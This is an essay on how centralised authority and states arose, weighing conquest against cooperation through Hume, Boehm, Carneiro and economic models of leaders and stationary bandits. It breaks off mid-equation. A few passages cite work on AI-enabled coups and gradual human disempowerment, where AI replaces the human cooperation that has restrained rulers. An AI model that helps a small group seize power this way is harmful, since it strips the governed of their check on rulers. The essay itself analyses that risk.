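# The origin of centralised authority and the concentration of power: aggression, cooperation and advanced AI

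## What is centralised authority, and what would count as its origin?

Centralised authority is a recognised right to make binding decisions for many communities, held by one person or one body. A king who can raise an army from a hundred villages has it, and so does a parliament that can tax them. Nobody had it for most of the human past. The anthropologist Carneiro wrote in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that people lived in self-governing bands and villages until perhaps 5000 BC, when villages began to combine into larger units, and that the first state appeared about a thousand years later.

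Scholars disagree about how centralised authority arose. On one account, some people overpowered others and organised the collection of tribute. On another, people accepted a common authority because it handled problems they could not solve alone, such as feuds, irrigation or defence. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that government rests on agreement, and Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued in the nineteenth that it serves exploitation. Economists have recently returned to the question using archaeological data.

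It has also returned in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The economist Kaushik Basu, in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, thinks that a handful of very rich people using AI to end democracy is a more realistic danger than AI agents turning on their makers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. Such worries rest on the historical premise that rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation and that this dependence restrained them. Testing it requires knowing whose cooperation rulers needed and for what.

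### Power, authority and the state

Power, in the broadest sense, is the ability to get one's way. Wentworth's online essay *Three Notions of "Power"* divides it into dominance (others yield to you), bargaining power (others give you things in trade) and the ability to bring about what you want. A person can have one without the others. For example, Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received foreign envoys who made a show of submission and brought him gifts, and he sent them home with gifts that were often worth more. One reader of the essay objected that dominance is at its core a credible threat, and that the habit of yielding only follows from it. The objection has some merit for the study of rulers, since taxes and laws depend on what happens to people who refuse.

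Authority is a claim to obedience that people accept as rightful, and it can exist with very little power behind it. *Historical Government* (Heldring, 2025) gives the example of the Alur of Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their king's task was to make rain and mediate disputes. He had no monopoly of violence and no recognisable civil servants. The communities under him were independent and recognised his authority for as long as they found it useful.

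The Alur did not have a state under any of these three definitions. The sociologist Max Weber, whose definition most economists follow, defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. The historian Charles Tilly left out legitimacy and defined states as organisations that wield coercion, are distinct from households and kin groups, and take clear priority in some respects over all other organisations within a substantial territory. Carneiro defined a state as "an autonomous political unit, encompassing many communities within its territory", with a central government that can collect taxes, draft men for work or war, and decree and enforce laws.

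Heldring finds such definitions too European and too narrow. Even the king of medieval France had little power beyond the area around his capital, and elsewhere he relied on the cooperation of local elites. Most societies in history had no state by the strict definitions, although every known community has had some way of making decisions for the whole group. Heldring therefore defines a state as a stable political community that provides some public goods. A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they contributed to it, such as a defensive wall. The government is the subset of members who provide these goods. By this definition the Alur have a state, and so does a stable community in which all the adults provide public goods together and nobody is in charge.

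The choice of definition also changes which society counts as the first state. Archaeologists often choose Uruk, a city in southern Iraq, from about 4000 BCE. Early writers on Uruk saw a centralised administration staffed by bureaucrats. The more recent research that Heldring summarises describes a looser set of kin communities that coordinated through the state, with officials who acted for their own communities. If that is right, Uruk was the first state by Heldring's definition but not a state by Tilly's, because kin groups ran it.

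If a state must have a government that can command, the first one appeared later. The earliest candidate is Susiana, in Iran, which dates from about 3800 BCE. Seshat, a database of past societies, classes it as a unitary state, meaning that the centre appoints and removes regional leaders and receives the taxes. Some scholars regard Susiana as an imitation of Uruk, and if it is excluded for that reason, the first state is Egypt, around 3100 BCE. Depending on these choices, the date of the first state can move by some nine centuries. Of the eight societies that Heldring treats as the usual candidates for first states, only Egypt, Susiana and the Zapotec state in Mexico count as unitary.

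None of these definitions is neutral between the theories of origin. Defining the state by its monopoly of force partly assumes that force created it, while defining it by public goods favours the view that cooperation did. The archaeological criteria have the same problem. In the Andes, monumental buildings and irrigation works came early, but scholars recognise a state only once they also find social ranks and predatory expansion, so they could hardly identify a peaceful one. Carneiro's list is the most practical of the four definitions for studying concentrated power, because a ruler can hold the powers to tax, conscript and enforce law in part, and can gain or lose them one at a time.

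### Two families of theory

The coercive theory holds that centralised authority originated in conquest or in extraction by the strong. For Marx and Engels, the strong were a propertied class. In their account, inequality came before the state, and Engels, whom Heldring quotes, wrote that the state perpetuated "the right of the possessing class to exploit the non-possessing". Carneiro also proposed a coercive theory, but his mechanism was war between villages whose defeated members had nowhere to flee.

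According to the cooperative theory, centralised authority arose because people gained from common decisions, dispute settlement or public works. Hobbes and Locke both began by imagining life without government and treated a social contract as the way out. Hobbes expected violence and looked to an absolute ruler for peace and security. Locke was more concerned with opposed interests, and wanted a limited government that would settle disputes, protect property and preserve the peace. Modern economists make a similar argument using the theory of public goods. If a village needs a wall, each villager does best by leaving the others to build it, so voluntary contributions fall short, and all of them may be better off under an authority that makes everyone contribute.

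The cooperative theory therefore allows for coercion too. Both sides accept that states use force, but they disagree about whether the people subject to that force gained from its introduction. Carneiro rejected the social contract because no human group ever subscribed to one. His objection works against the idea that people founded the state by explicit agreement. It is weaker against the economists' version, which requires only that people went along with an arrangement because they did better under it than without it.

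### Why Hobbes is hard to place

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade in which England had fought a civil war, executed its king and become a republic. Many thought the republic illegitimate because it ultimately depended on Oliver Cromwell's army. Whether people owed obedience to the winner was a practical question for Hobbes's readers.

Hobbes's best-known answer is a covenant among equals. Each person gives up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same, and Hobbes calls the united multitude a commonwealth. But he also describes a "commonwealth by acquisition", in which people submit to a conqueror because they fear he will kill them. For Hobbes, the only difference is that people who choose a sovereign do so out of fear of one another rather than of the sovereign. He holds that victory alone gives the conqueror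 no right over the defeated man, who becomes a servant only when he promises obedience in return for his life and bodily liberty.

For Hobbes, a promise made at sword-point counts as consent. If he is right, every conquest that ends in submission is also a contract, and no discovery about early states could favour the conquest theory over the contract theory, or the reverse. The two can be distinguished only by asking where the danger comes from. A village that accepts a judge to end its feuds, or a commander to keep off raiders, gains protection from a danger it would have faced anyway, whereas a village that submits to the raiders themselves does so to avoid harm that they would inflict. Some cases mix the two. The economist Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit" is a robber who settles down, taxes his victims regularly and keeps other robbers away. His subjects may well prefer him to the alternative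 without ever having wanted him.

### Beginning, lasting and enforcing

Arguments about how authority began often turn into arguments about other questions. One is why it lasted, which needs its own explanation because people born under a government had no part in setting it up. Another is how soldiers, officials and tax collectors come to cooperate with the ruler and with one another, which an account of the bargain or battle between ruler and subjects can leave out entirely.

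David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, distinguished how government began from how it persists. In *Of the Original Contract*, he agreed with the contract theorists that it began by consent, because people are so nearly equal in bodily strength, and even in mental powers until education develops them, that nothing else could first have brought them under authority. But he disagreed with philosophers who claimed that mature government still "rests on no other foundation". Elsewhere he suggested that the first leaders rose through valour, force, integrity or prudence, and that once government exists, regard for birth, rank and station does much to sustain it. Evidence that the first kings ruled by agreement therefore would not show that their descendants did, and evidence that a later king lived by plunder would not show that his kingdom began that way.

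In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, in the most despotic and military governments as well as the freest. Even a despot who uses an army to control his subjects depends on the opinion of his soldiers. Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

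Hume's premise that the governed have the greater force is true only of their combined force. A few hundred soldiers who act together can beat many thousands of people who cannot agree on when to rise. Opinion also need not mean approval. A guard who despises the emperor may still obey because he expects the other guards to obey and to punish him if he does not. A ruler can therefore need the cooperation of far fewer people than he rules, though on Hume's argument he always needs some. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argue that AI could change this by doing work for which rulers have so far needed human supporters.

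### What evidence would favour each theory

Heldring reasons that the two theories predict states in different places. If extraction created states, they should appear where extraction yields the most, whereas if cooperation created them, they should appear where the gains from acting together are large enough to justify the effort, compared with alternatives such as moving away.

In practice the maps overlap, because a fertile river valley offers both a rich harvest to seize and canals that nobody can dig alone. The ruins are ambiguous as well. A large building may have housed rulers or served as a communal meeting place, and a list of tribute could record plunder or payment for a service. As Heldring remarks in the American Economic Association's *Testing two theories of the origin of government* (2023), the people who gather data on governments are part of governments themselves, so written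 records contain little about what came before.

The most useful evidence comes from events that move the returns to cooperation and the returns to extraction in opposite directions. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, study shifts in the course of the rivers of southern Iraq. A farmer beside a river could water his fields by cutting a small hole in the bank. When the river moved away, he needed a canal, which required the agreement of everyone who lived between him and the water. His dry fields were also hardly worth robbing. The cooperative theory therefore implies that new states formed where the river had moved away, while the coercive theory implies that they formed where it still ran. Allen and colleagues found them where the river had moved away. This is strong evidence for southern Iraq, but it cannot settle how states began in Egypt or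 Peru. Heldring (2025) surveys the literature in *The Origins of Government and the State* and judges the dispute unresolved.

The order of events can also help identify the origin. Canals and assemblies that predate any sign of guards or palaces would suggest that authority began with cooperation, while burnt villages and tribute that predate any public works would suggest conquest.

Even clear evidence that centralised authority began through cooperation would leave room for plenty of later extraction. In the American Economic Association interview, Heldring describes how this shift can happen. People who work together have to enforce some of their agreements. In early Mesopotamia they did this on a small scale, within lineages (groups of families with a common ancestor). Over time the cities centralised the means of enforcement, which created an imbalance of power between those who enforced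 agreements and those who did not. This can happen without anyone planning it. Villagers who want everyone to help with a canal have good reason to support a man with guards and a grain store, and he can later use both against them, when they no longer have the means to enforce anything themselves.

Hume thought that people in high office usually have a visible interest in impartial administration, though private passions often lead them astray. Much depends on who the guards are. If they come from the lineages and can go home to them, the man in charge has to keep the lineages content, but if he feeds and pays the guards himself, he may need to keep only the guards content.

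## How did temporary war leaders become permanent rulers?

Leaders in many small societies had no guards of their own, and their followers could get rid of them.

### Leaders without guards

Many hunting, herding and gardening peoples have had leaders but no rulers, and their adult men have lived more or less as political equals. The anthropologist Morton Fried explained this by what he called levelling mechanisms, parts of a people's way of life that keep them equal even if nobody intends it. People who often move camp cannot pile up wealth, and sharing large game keeps anyone in a band from becoming much richer than the others.

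Christopher Boehm, another anthropologist, disagreed in a 1993 article excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*. He pointed out that egalitarian peoples include settled gardeners and cattle herders as well as nomads. These peoples have little in common except small local groups and a dislike of hierarchy, so he concluded that they keep themselves equal on purpose. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", meaning that followers act together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They begin by ridiculing a bossy leader or ignoring his orders. If he persists, they may depose him, drive him out or kill him.

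Boehm's survey of ethnographic reports found killings on several continents. Some Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, also in Australia, handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to a vengeance party from another people. In South America, the Yaruro killed a "chief" who had been making his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a single person could carry out the killing by stealth, at little risk.

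Boehm's evidence is limited to episodes that ethnographers happened to record, so it cannot show how often would-be rulers succeeded. Some of the executions he lists, such as those among the Eskimo, punished repeat murderers and had no obvious connection with political ambition. Intentions are also hard to establish. Boehm set aside the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer doubted that they were consciously picking out aggressive men. The reports also come from recent centuries, so applying them to prehistory requires a further inference. These problems weaken the case for deliberate levelling as a general explanation of equality more than they weaken Boehm's narrower observation that a community can readily kill a leader where there are no feuds and the leader has no "bodyguards" or loyal "police force".

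Even without bodyguards, some people are harder to remove than others. In societies with feuds, a man's clan may take revenge on his killers, unless they belong to the clan themselves. *Leadership in an Egalitarian Society* (von Rueden, Gurven and colleagues, 2014) found that the leaders elected by the Tsimane of Bolivia tend to be physically strong and to have more kin. The Tsimane are relatively egalitarian foragers and gardeners, and the finding does not suggest that their leaders are becoming tyrants, but the same traits would help a man stay in charge after his neighbours had tired of him. Boehm thought this danger was permanent, and an extract in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* describes "potentially explosive political tension" in any society of this kind.

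The French anthropologist Pierre Clastres had reached a similar view in *Society Against the State* (1974) by studying chiefs in lowland South America. These chiefs had no power to give orders. A chief made speeches every day about living peacefully as the ancestors had, while everyone else carried on with what they were doing and pretended not to listen. He had to give away his possessions when asked, and he could settle quarrels only by persuasion. In return he had prestige and often several wives. Clastres argued that the community kept its chief permanently in its debt so that he could never turn his position into power.

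Clastres made this sound more universal than it was. Carneiro (2012), in *The Circumscription Theory*, counts the Omagua and the Tapajós of the Amazon among the peoples who formed chiefdoms, groups of villages under one permanent leader. Epidemics after European contact also destroyed many larger societies, and some of the small villages that ethnographers later visited may have been their remnants.

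### Command for the length of a war

People who would not take orders at home often agreed to take them in war. An attack is worse than useless if the fighters arrive at different times, and each of them would rather somebody else stood at the front. Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010), in *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, counted war leaders in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of societies chosen to represent the world's regions and cultures. Among the foraging societies, 74% had informal leaders in battle and 7% had formal ones. Among societies that lived by gardening and shifting cultivation, 35% had informal war leaders and 55% had formal ones. Leadership in war is therefore common even at very small scales, but these figures do not measure whether any of the leaders kept their powers afterwards.

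The evidence that such powers usually lapsed comes from case studies. Clastres describes how the Apache followed Geronimo in a campaign of revenge after Mexican soldiers killed his family. Once they had their revenge, most wanted to stop, and after that he could seldom persuade more than a handful to join him. Fousiwe, a Yanomami war leader, tried to push his people into a war, but they refused. He went on without them, and his enemies killed him with arrows.

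According to Julius Caesar's *Gallic War*, from the 50s BC, the Germanic peoples similarly chose commanders with the power of life and death when they went to war, and had no common magistrate in peacetime. Rome had a comparable office, the dictatorship, which was an emergency command with a time limit.

Tacitus, writing in AD 98, gave a milder picture in his *Germania*. He wrote that the Germans chose their kings for noble birth and their commanders for courage. The kings did not have unlimited power, and the commanders led more by example than by giving orders. Only priests could chain, flog or execute a man. The whole assembly decided important matters. A king or chief could try to persuade it, and the warriors shouted him down if they disliked his proposal or clashed their spears if they approved.

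Caesar and Tacitus disagree about who could execute a warrior. One of them may be wrong, or the custom may have differed between peoples or changed in the 150 years between them. Neither was neutral, since Caesar was justifying his own wars and Tacitus liked to contrast virtuous barbarians with a corrupt Rome. But both distinguish the right to lead in battle from the right to rule at home.

### How a leader acquired his own armed men

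Besides the assembly, Tacitus described the *comitatus*, a retinue of companions who fought for a leading man personally. They competed for the place nearest to him and credited their own brave deeds to him. A companion who survived a battle in which his leader fell was disgraced for life. The leader gave them warhorses, spears and plain but plentiful feasts, which served as their pay. Tacitus remarked that a leader could keep a large retinue only through violence and war, because plunder paid for it. When a people had been at peace for too long, many of its young nobles left to join other peoples who were at war.

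A farmer who answers a call to arms wants to win and go home, but a commander's companions live off war, and peace threatens their income as well as his. Repeated war therefore gave the companions a reason to keep him in command even when the rest of the community had no further use for him. It also gave him a group of armed men who would fight anyone who came to remove him, which Boehm's murdered bullies had lacked.

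There were rules for dividing plunder, though, and the warriors knew them. Gregory of Tours, a sixth-century bishop, writes that after a raid in the 480s Clovis, king of the Franks, asked his army for a church vessel in addition to his share. One soldier struck it with his axe and told the king that he would get only what he won by lot. Clovis did not retaliate then. A year later, while inspecting the troops, he found fault with the same man's weapons and split his skull. Gregory wrote about a century afterwards and may have embellished the story, and Clovis had inherited his kingship rather than starting as a temporary war leader. In Gregory's account, the king could not openly break the rule about plunder, but his command over the troops at an inspection allowed him to kill the man who had held him to it.

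Raids do not bring in a steady income, so a leader who wanted to stay in power needed other people who depended on him. In Gaul, nobles gained such dependants partly through debt. Caesar reports that many commoners, under pressure from debts, heavy tribute or the violence of powerful men, bound themselves to nobles, who then had nearly the rights of masters over them. When the Helvetii, a people in what is now Switzerland, put the nobleman Orgetorix on trial for plotting to make himself king, he brought about ten thousand of his own people and all his clients and debtors, and so avoided having to plead. The magistrates were raising an army against him when he died, perhaps by suicide. A few determined men could remove a village bully, but Orgetorix had so many dependants that the Helvetii had to prepare for something like a civil war.

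Communities sometimes still stopped leaders from becoming kings. The Arverni of central Gaul killed Celtillus, who had been the leading man in all Gaul, because he wanted to be king. Tacitus writes in the *Annals* that Arminius, who had destroyed three Roman legions in AD 9, sought kingship once the Romans had withdrawn. In his account, Arminius's own people took up arms for their freedom, and after fighting with mixed results, his relatives killed him by treachery.

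Celtillus's son Vercingetorix called his father's dependants to arms in 52 BC, when Gaul was rising against Caesar. His uncle and the other leading men threw him out of the town of Gergovia. He recruited followers in the countryside, who were poor and desperate by Caesar's hostile account, then returned with them and expelled his opponents. His followers hailed him as king. The other Gallic peoples chose him as their common commander after that, and he enforced discipline with torture and death by fire. He therefore had an armed following before he was granted the command. Caesar defeated him within the year, so we can't know whether he would have given up the command after a victory.

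A son could inherit his father's standing and companions as well as his dependants. Tacitus mentions that a father's great services could win high standing even for a boy. Companions also had a practical reason to support the heir of the man who fed them, because a rival who won the succession might replace them with his own companions. Once a community expected the son to follow, he no longer had to earn the position in battle, and rivals could no longer claim it by outdoing him there. The regard for birth and rank that Hume described could then partly replace the companions' armed force in upholding his rule.

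All these European cases have a weakness as evidence for how rulers first arose. Rome traded with the peoples on its frontier, hired their warriors and paid some of their leaders. Arminius had served in the Roman army. Leaders there may have built up their retinues partly with Roman money, and nobody who lived before the first states could have done that.

### Carneiro's war leader

Robert Carneiro came to think that much the same process created the first chiefdoms. In 1970 he supposed that the strongest village conquered its neighbours one after another. By 2012 he doubted that most chiefdoms had begun this way, and thought instead that the commander of an alliance of villages had played the main role. He called this commander the "pendragon", after a Welsh title for a temporary war chief.

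In Carneiro's new account, allied villages choose a commander for a campaign and give him almost unlimited power over their warriors, including the power of life and death. At first he gives up nearly all of this power when the fighting ends. As wars become more frequent, the alliance stays on a war footing much of the time, and he has repeated opportunities to use and extend his powers. Warriors who have often served under him and benefited from it become personally loyal, and they help him keep his powers in peacetime and overcome anyone who objects. People come to accept him as the rightful chief, or if not him, his successor, most likely his son. Carneiro adds that the commander may equally have been an ordinary village chief whom the others promoted in wartime. The Sumerian *lugal*, whose title later meant king, may have begun in a similar way.

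Carneiro insists that the sequence is more than conjecture. For the sequence itself he cites his own 1998 chapter, which has the word "Conjectures" in its title, but he also says that written sources document it for parts of northern Venezuela and Guyana, where people were almost constantly at war in the sixteenth century. The evidence he describes from there concerns the ordeals a would-be village chief had to endure without flinching: drinking a gourd of hot pepper juice, being mercilessly flogged, hanging for hours in a hammock over a low fire, or lying in one full of stinging ants. This is good evidence that these villages wanted tough leaders in war, but it does not show how any of those leaders kept his command when a war was over.

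The anthropologist Donald Kurtz thought Carneiro's revision added little to the original theory. In *State Origins*, Kurtz (2012) argued that Carneiro had gathered his ethnographic examples indiscriminately and that a controlled comparison of cases would be more convincing. He also objected to treating war as the prime mover. In his own version, population growth, concentrated resources, confined territory and war all affect one another, and war may or may not result.

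Kurtz did welcome the pendragon, because he thinks the decisive change in political evolution is from personal standing to office. A war leader's authority is personal and fades with his reputation, whereas an office is a fixed set of powers that only its holder may legitimately use and that passes to a successor when he dies. Carneiro's scenario includes two ingredients of this change, loyal warriors and a son who succeeds the leader, but does not explain how personal standing becomes an office. Warriors loyal to one man may well disperse when he dies. An office exists only if people obey a successor who has never led them, and the warriors alone cannot secure that obedience from villagers who outnumber them.

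The revision is also hard to reconcile with Carneiro's claim that no political unit has ever willingly surrendered its sovereignty. In the new version, the villages agree to put their warriors under someone else's command for the length of a war. They then lose the rest of their independence because they cannot take that command back. The force that makes the chiefdom permanent comes from inside the alliance, from the men the villages sent to fight.

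### When followers gain from a leader, and when they are stuck

Hooper and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when self-interested people would voluntarily accept a leader. In the model, each member of a group can contribute to a common task at a personal cost *c*. Each contribution produces a benefit *b*, which all *n* members share equally, so the contributor gets back only *b*/*n*. If *b*/*n* is smaller than *c*, each member does best by letting the others work.

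Suppose that *b* is 2, *c* is 1 and the group has 20 members. If everyone contributes, each person gives up 1, receives 2 and is better off by 1. But each person gets back only 0.1 from their own contribution of 1. Without enforcement, nobody contributes and everybody ends up with zero.

The members could watch one another and punish slackers. In the model, watching one person lowers a member's payoff by 0.05 per round, so watching 19 others lowers it by 0.95, which uses up almost the whole gain. Members who contribute but leave the watching to others do better than those who also watch. Mutual enforcement can therefore work in a small group but collapses in a large one.

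Now suppose the 20 hand the job to a twenty-first person, the leader. Watching all of them costs the leader 1 per round. If everyone contributes, the group produces 40, and the leader takes a fraction *t* of it. The leader breaks even when *t* equals the cost of watching one person divided by *b*, which is 2.5%. The followers gain as long as *t* is below 1 − *c*/*b*, which is 50%. If *t* is between 2.5% and 50%, the leader and the followers all do better than if nobody cooperated.

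The leader's share within this range depends on how easily the followers can replace him. If several equally able people are willing to lead and the group picks whoever asks for the smallest share, they undercut one another until the leader is no better off than a follower. In the example, this happens at a share of about 4.8%. If followers would lose something by revolting or choosing again, the leader can take an extra amount just below that loss. If nobody else is available to lead, he can take up to 50%. Above that, his followers would rather break up the group. Hooper and colleagues add that the share can also rise when followers would lose a lot by moving away. The table shows the shares for the 20 followers. The losses of 0.3 and 0.4 are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

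| Situation | Leader's maximum share | Each follower's gain per round | Leader's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader and no enforcement | none | 0 | none |
| Several candidates, free to replace | 4.8% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Replacing the leader costs each follower 0.3 | 19.8% | 0.60 | 6.90 |
| No other candidate, free to leave | 50% | 0 | 19 |
| No other candidate, leaving costs each follower 0.4 | 70% | −0.40 | 27 |

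In the last row, the followers are worse off than if they had never had a leader, but they stay because leaving would be no better. The leader's task has not changed. An observer who saw 20 people working, paying and not rebelling could not tell whether they were in this row or the second. Leaving might be hard because enemies hold the surrounding land or, as in Carneiro's circumscription theory, because the land beyond is desert or mountain. The leader's men might also punish deserters.

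The model does not include such men, which is its main weakness as an explanation of rulers. It assumes that the leader can inflict a loss of 1.5 on a slacker while losing only 0.15 himself. This may be realistic if everyone approves of the punishment, but a leader on his own cannot punish 20 people who have turned against him. He needs helpers, who will want part of his share, and once he has them he is much harder to replace. Replacing him is also a collective task of the kind the group needed a leader for, since each follower would prefer the others to take the risk.

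Among whale hunters, leadership has been stronger where people hunted in crews, as the theory predicts. In northern Alaska in the nineteenth century, crews of seven to ten Inuit hunted bowhead whales of around 10,000 kg under a formal chief, who also managed the sharing of the meat. The nearby Mackenzie Inuit drove belugas of about 400 kg into shallow water from one-man kayaks. Each hunter kept the animals he had harpooned, and leadership was much weaker. In Lamalera, in Indonesia, sperm-whale crews of eight to twelve have managers, while people in the same community who fish with hooks and nets do not. These leaders did not become kings, and Hooper and colleagues expect the demand for leadership to explain only part of the inequality of rank in human societies. They also observe that rich land concentrated in a few places encourages both leadership in war and domination within the group,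 which makes the two hard to separate in the record.

Cooperation and aggression both help turn a war leader into a ruler, but they predominate at different stages. People first accept a commander because enemies threaten them, or because they want a share of what the enemies have. The allies cooperate with one another, even when their purpose is to raid others. Later, the villages increasingly obey because they fear the commander's own companions. There is good evidence that many societies granted command for a war and took it back, and that they killed or abandoned leaders who tried to keep it. There is no well-documented case of the complete change to hereditary rule from before the first states, only a plausible sequence with evidence for its separate parts. If this sequence is right, the commander got his powers by consent, but his companions made it impossible for the villages to withdraw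 them.

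## Did the first states arise from conquest and extraction?

Older theories hold that the first rulers were outsiders who conquered their subjects, rather than war leaders who kept their command over people who had once chosen them. The German sociologist Franz Oppenheimer gave one of the best-known versions early in the twentieth century. In Carneiro's summary, the state emerged when herding nomads conquered settled farmers, combining the farmers' capacity to produce with the nomads' energy.

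Carneiro objected that states arose in Mexico and Peru even though the Americas had no herding nomads before Europeans arrived. He also objected that nomadic herding in the Old World developed only after the earliest states had appeared. Oppenheimer's theory can therefore explain at most some later kingdoms.

These objections count against conquest by herders but not against conquest in general, and Carneiro himself thought that only force could have produced the state. He listed evidence of war during early state formation in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China, Mexico, Peru and elsewhere. But people have also fought wars in many places where no state appeared. War might be necessary for a state to form, but something else must explain why it led to states in some places and not in others.

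### Why the defeated stayed

Carneiro's answer was circumscription, a setting in which deserts, mountains, sea or neighbours keep the defeated from moving away. He developed the idea by comparing the Amazon basin with the coastal valleys of Peru, starting in each from a time when people farmed but every village was still independent.

Amazonian villages had plenty of room. Even in relatively crowded areas they were 10 or 15 miles apart, and a growing village usually split, often before it reached 100 people. Villages fought often, but for revenge, women or prestige and seldom for land. The losers could move elsewhere in the forest and farm about as well as before, so the victors could not easily have collected tribute from them. War in Amazonia therefore scattered the villages and kept them independent.

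The Peruvian valleys were narrow strips of farmland enclosed by desert, mountains and sea. Here too villages grew and split at first, until they had filled all the land that was easy to farm. They then began to fight over land, even before the shortage drove them to irrigate systematically. They later built terraces and irrigation channels, but the population grew faster than the supply of new fields, and the wars became more frequent and intense. A defeated village now had nowhere to go. Victors who did not kill or expel its people let them stay in return for tribute, and sometimes absorbed the village altogether.

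Repeated conquests of this kind produced chiefdoms, which then fought one another. Each round left fewer, larger chiefdoms, until one held a whole valley and was centralised enough to count as a state. The strongest valley kingdoms conquered other valleys, and the process ended with the Inca empire.

Conquest also changed how people lived within these units. Rulers appointed men who had distinguished themselves in war to govern conquered land, collect taxes and raise labour for irrigation works, roads and temples. Prisoners became servants and slaves. People who had lost their land moved to the towns and made goods for the ruling class, which paid them with food it had taken in tax. In this account, large public works come after conquest and depend on it.

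According to a common theory, farming produced more food than farmers needed, and this surplus made rulers and officials possible. Carneiro had reason to doubt this from his fieldwork in the 1950s among the Kuikuru, a village people of the upper Xingu River in Brazil. *The Making of Knowledge* (Chernela, 2025) recounts his finding that they could feed themselves with as little as four hours' work a day and could have grown far more manioc (cassava), but had no reason to. Other Amazonian peoples did grow a surplus once European settlers wanted to buy it. Carneiro thought people in Peru grew one because conquerors demanded tribute.

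He called his reconstruction of events in Peru "admittedly inferential", though he thought it consistent with the archaeology. Nobody recorded the wars between the first valley villages, and the archaeologists Kent Flannery and Joyce Marcus have noted that a battle is among the hardest events to document through excavation. A lack of burnt villages is therefore weak evidence of peace. But without such remains, the theory rests on what would have been likely in such a valley.

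### The exceptions

Carneiro discussed several places that seemed to contradict his theory. Chiefdoms existed along the Amazon in the sixteenth century, although the forest stretched back for hundreds of miles. He replied that the best land was the narrow floodplain, which the river covered with fresh silt every year. Villagers could flee into the forest only by giving up this soil and access to the river, so many submitted instead. He called this resource concentration. On the Peruvian coast, larger political units seem to have begun forming while people still lived mainly by fishing. He argued that the rich wild food there lay along a thin strip of shore, which people fought over as they later fought over fields.

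Northern China and the Maya lowlands had no sharp natural boundaries either. To explain how states arose there, he borrowed the idea of social circumscription from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who had studied the Yanomamö. The Yanomamö lived in open forest, but villages at the centre of their territory had neighbours on every side and could not easily move. These villages were larger, fought more and had stronger headmen than those at the edge. Because the villages remained independent, the Yanomamö illustrate a pressure towards larger political units but not the formation of one.

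Critics also objected that chiefdoms had arisen where there was no shortage of land. Carneiro answered in 2012 that a shortage may be hard to see. Farmers who clear forest plots normally leave them fallow for about twenty years. If they have to return after twelve or fifteen, they are already short of land, even though a visitor would see forest all around. By then he had also conceded that circumscription only speeds up state formation and is not essential to it. He compared it to the lid of a pressure cooker, without which water still boils, but more slowly. States did arise in western Europe and the Maya lowlands, but much later than in Egypt or Mesopotamia.

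Each of these replies is plausible, but together they make the theory harder to test. If mountains, good soil or neighbours can each hem people in, and a shortage of land can be invisible, nearly every place with a state will count as circumscribed. Chernela reports that critics found the idea of circumscription too simple and too poorly defined to measure. The anthropologist Robert Graber tried to measure it by multiplying the rate of population growth by how much something kept people from spreading out. He tested the measure on the westward expansion of North American colonists between 1625 and 1900 and found the expected link with war. But these colonists already lived under governments, so his test cannot show that crowding creates a state.

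The evidence for war has a similar weakness. Carneiro wrote that he knew of no chiefdom or state that had arisen without war playing a significant role at some stage. But he also believed that nearly all independent villages had fought wars. If so, every state would have war in its past, whether or not war had caused any of them to form. In 1970 he had cited the historian Jan Vansina's work on central African kingdoms as evidence for conquest, but Vansina later came to believe that such kingdoms owed more to ideology than to any other force. Carneiro countered by citing Eleonora L'vova, another specialist, who pointed out that oral traditions name war chiefs as the first rulers of the Luba, Lunda and Kuba states. Such traditions may preserve a memory of conquest, or they may flatter a dynasty by giving it a warlike founder.

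If the first states formed when a victor absorbed his neighbours one after another, they should have had a clear centre. The Zapotec state in Mexico fits this account well. It covered about 20,000 square kilometres, and archaeologists identify it partly by its predatory expansion. Egypt, with its centralised bureaucracy and strong army, also fits. But Heldring reports that the Seshat database classes four of the eight usual candidates for first states as "quasi-polities", with either no discernible central authority or many independent groups: Harappa in the Indus valley, Erlitou in China, Cuicuilco in Mexico and the early Andean states. The Andean case fits Carneiro's theory poorly, although archaeologists have found fortresses and signs of a warrior elite there. Conquest therefore explains only some of the first states well.

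### Why a conqueror would tax and protect

Circumscription explains why the losers stay, but the victors must also want them to. A defeated village is worth keeping only if the victors can go on collecting from it. Carneiro mentions the Mae Enga of highland New Guinea, who drove defeated enemies off their land and kept it for themselves. The Natchez and related peoples of the south-eastern United States also fought for land without absorbing the people on it.

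Mancur Olson's stationary bandit has a reason to keep taxing people and to limit how much he takes. Suppose a population produces 100 units of output when untaxed, and people work less as the tax rate *t* rises, so that output is 100(1 − *t*). A roving bandit takes everything he finds, so he gets 100 units from a full harvest, but only once, because nobody will plant for him again.

A bandit who stays and lives only on tax at rate *t* receives *t* × 100(1 − *t*) each year. He gets 24 at a rate of 40% or 60%, and 25 at 50%. A rate of 50% brings in the most because *t* and 1 − *t* add up to one, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. At that rate his subjects produce 50 and keep 25, which leaves them poor but better off than under a bandit who takes everything.

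Now suppose that the rulers are a group who also farm or trade, and who earn a quarter of all income left after tax. Their total is the tax plus this quarter:

100*t*(1 − *t*) + ¼ × 100(1 − *t*)(1 − *t*) = 75(1 − *t*)(⅓ + *t*)

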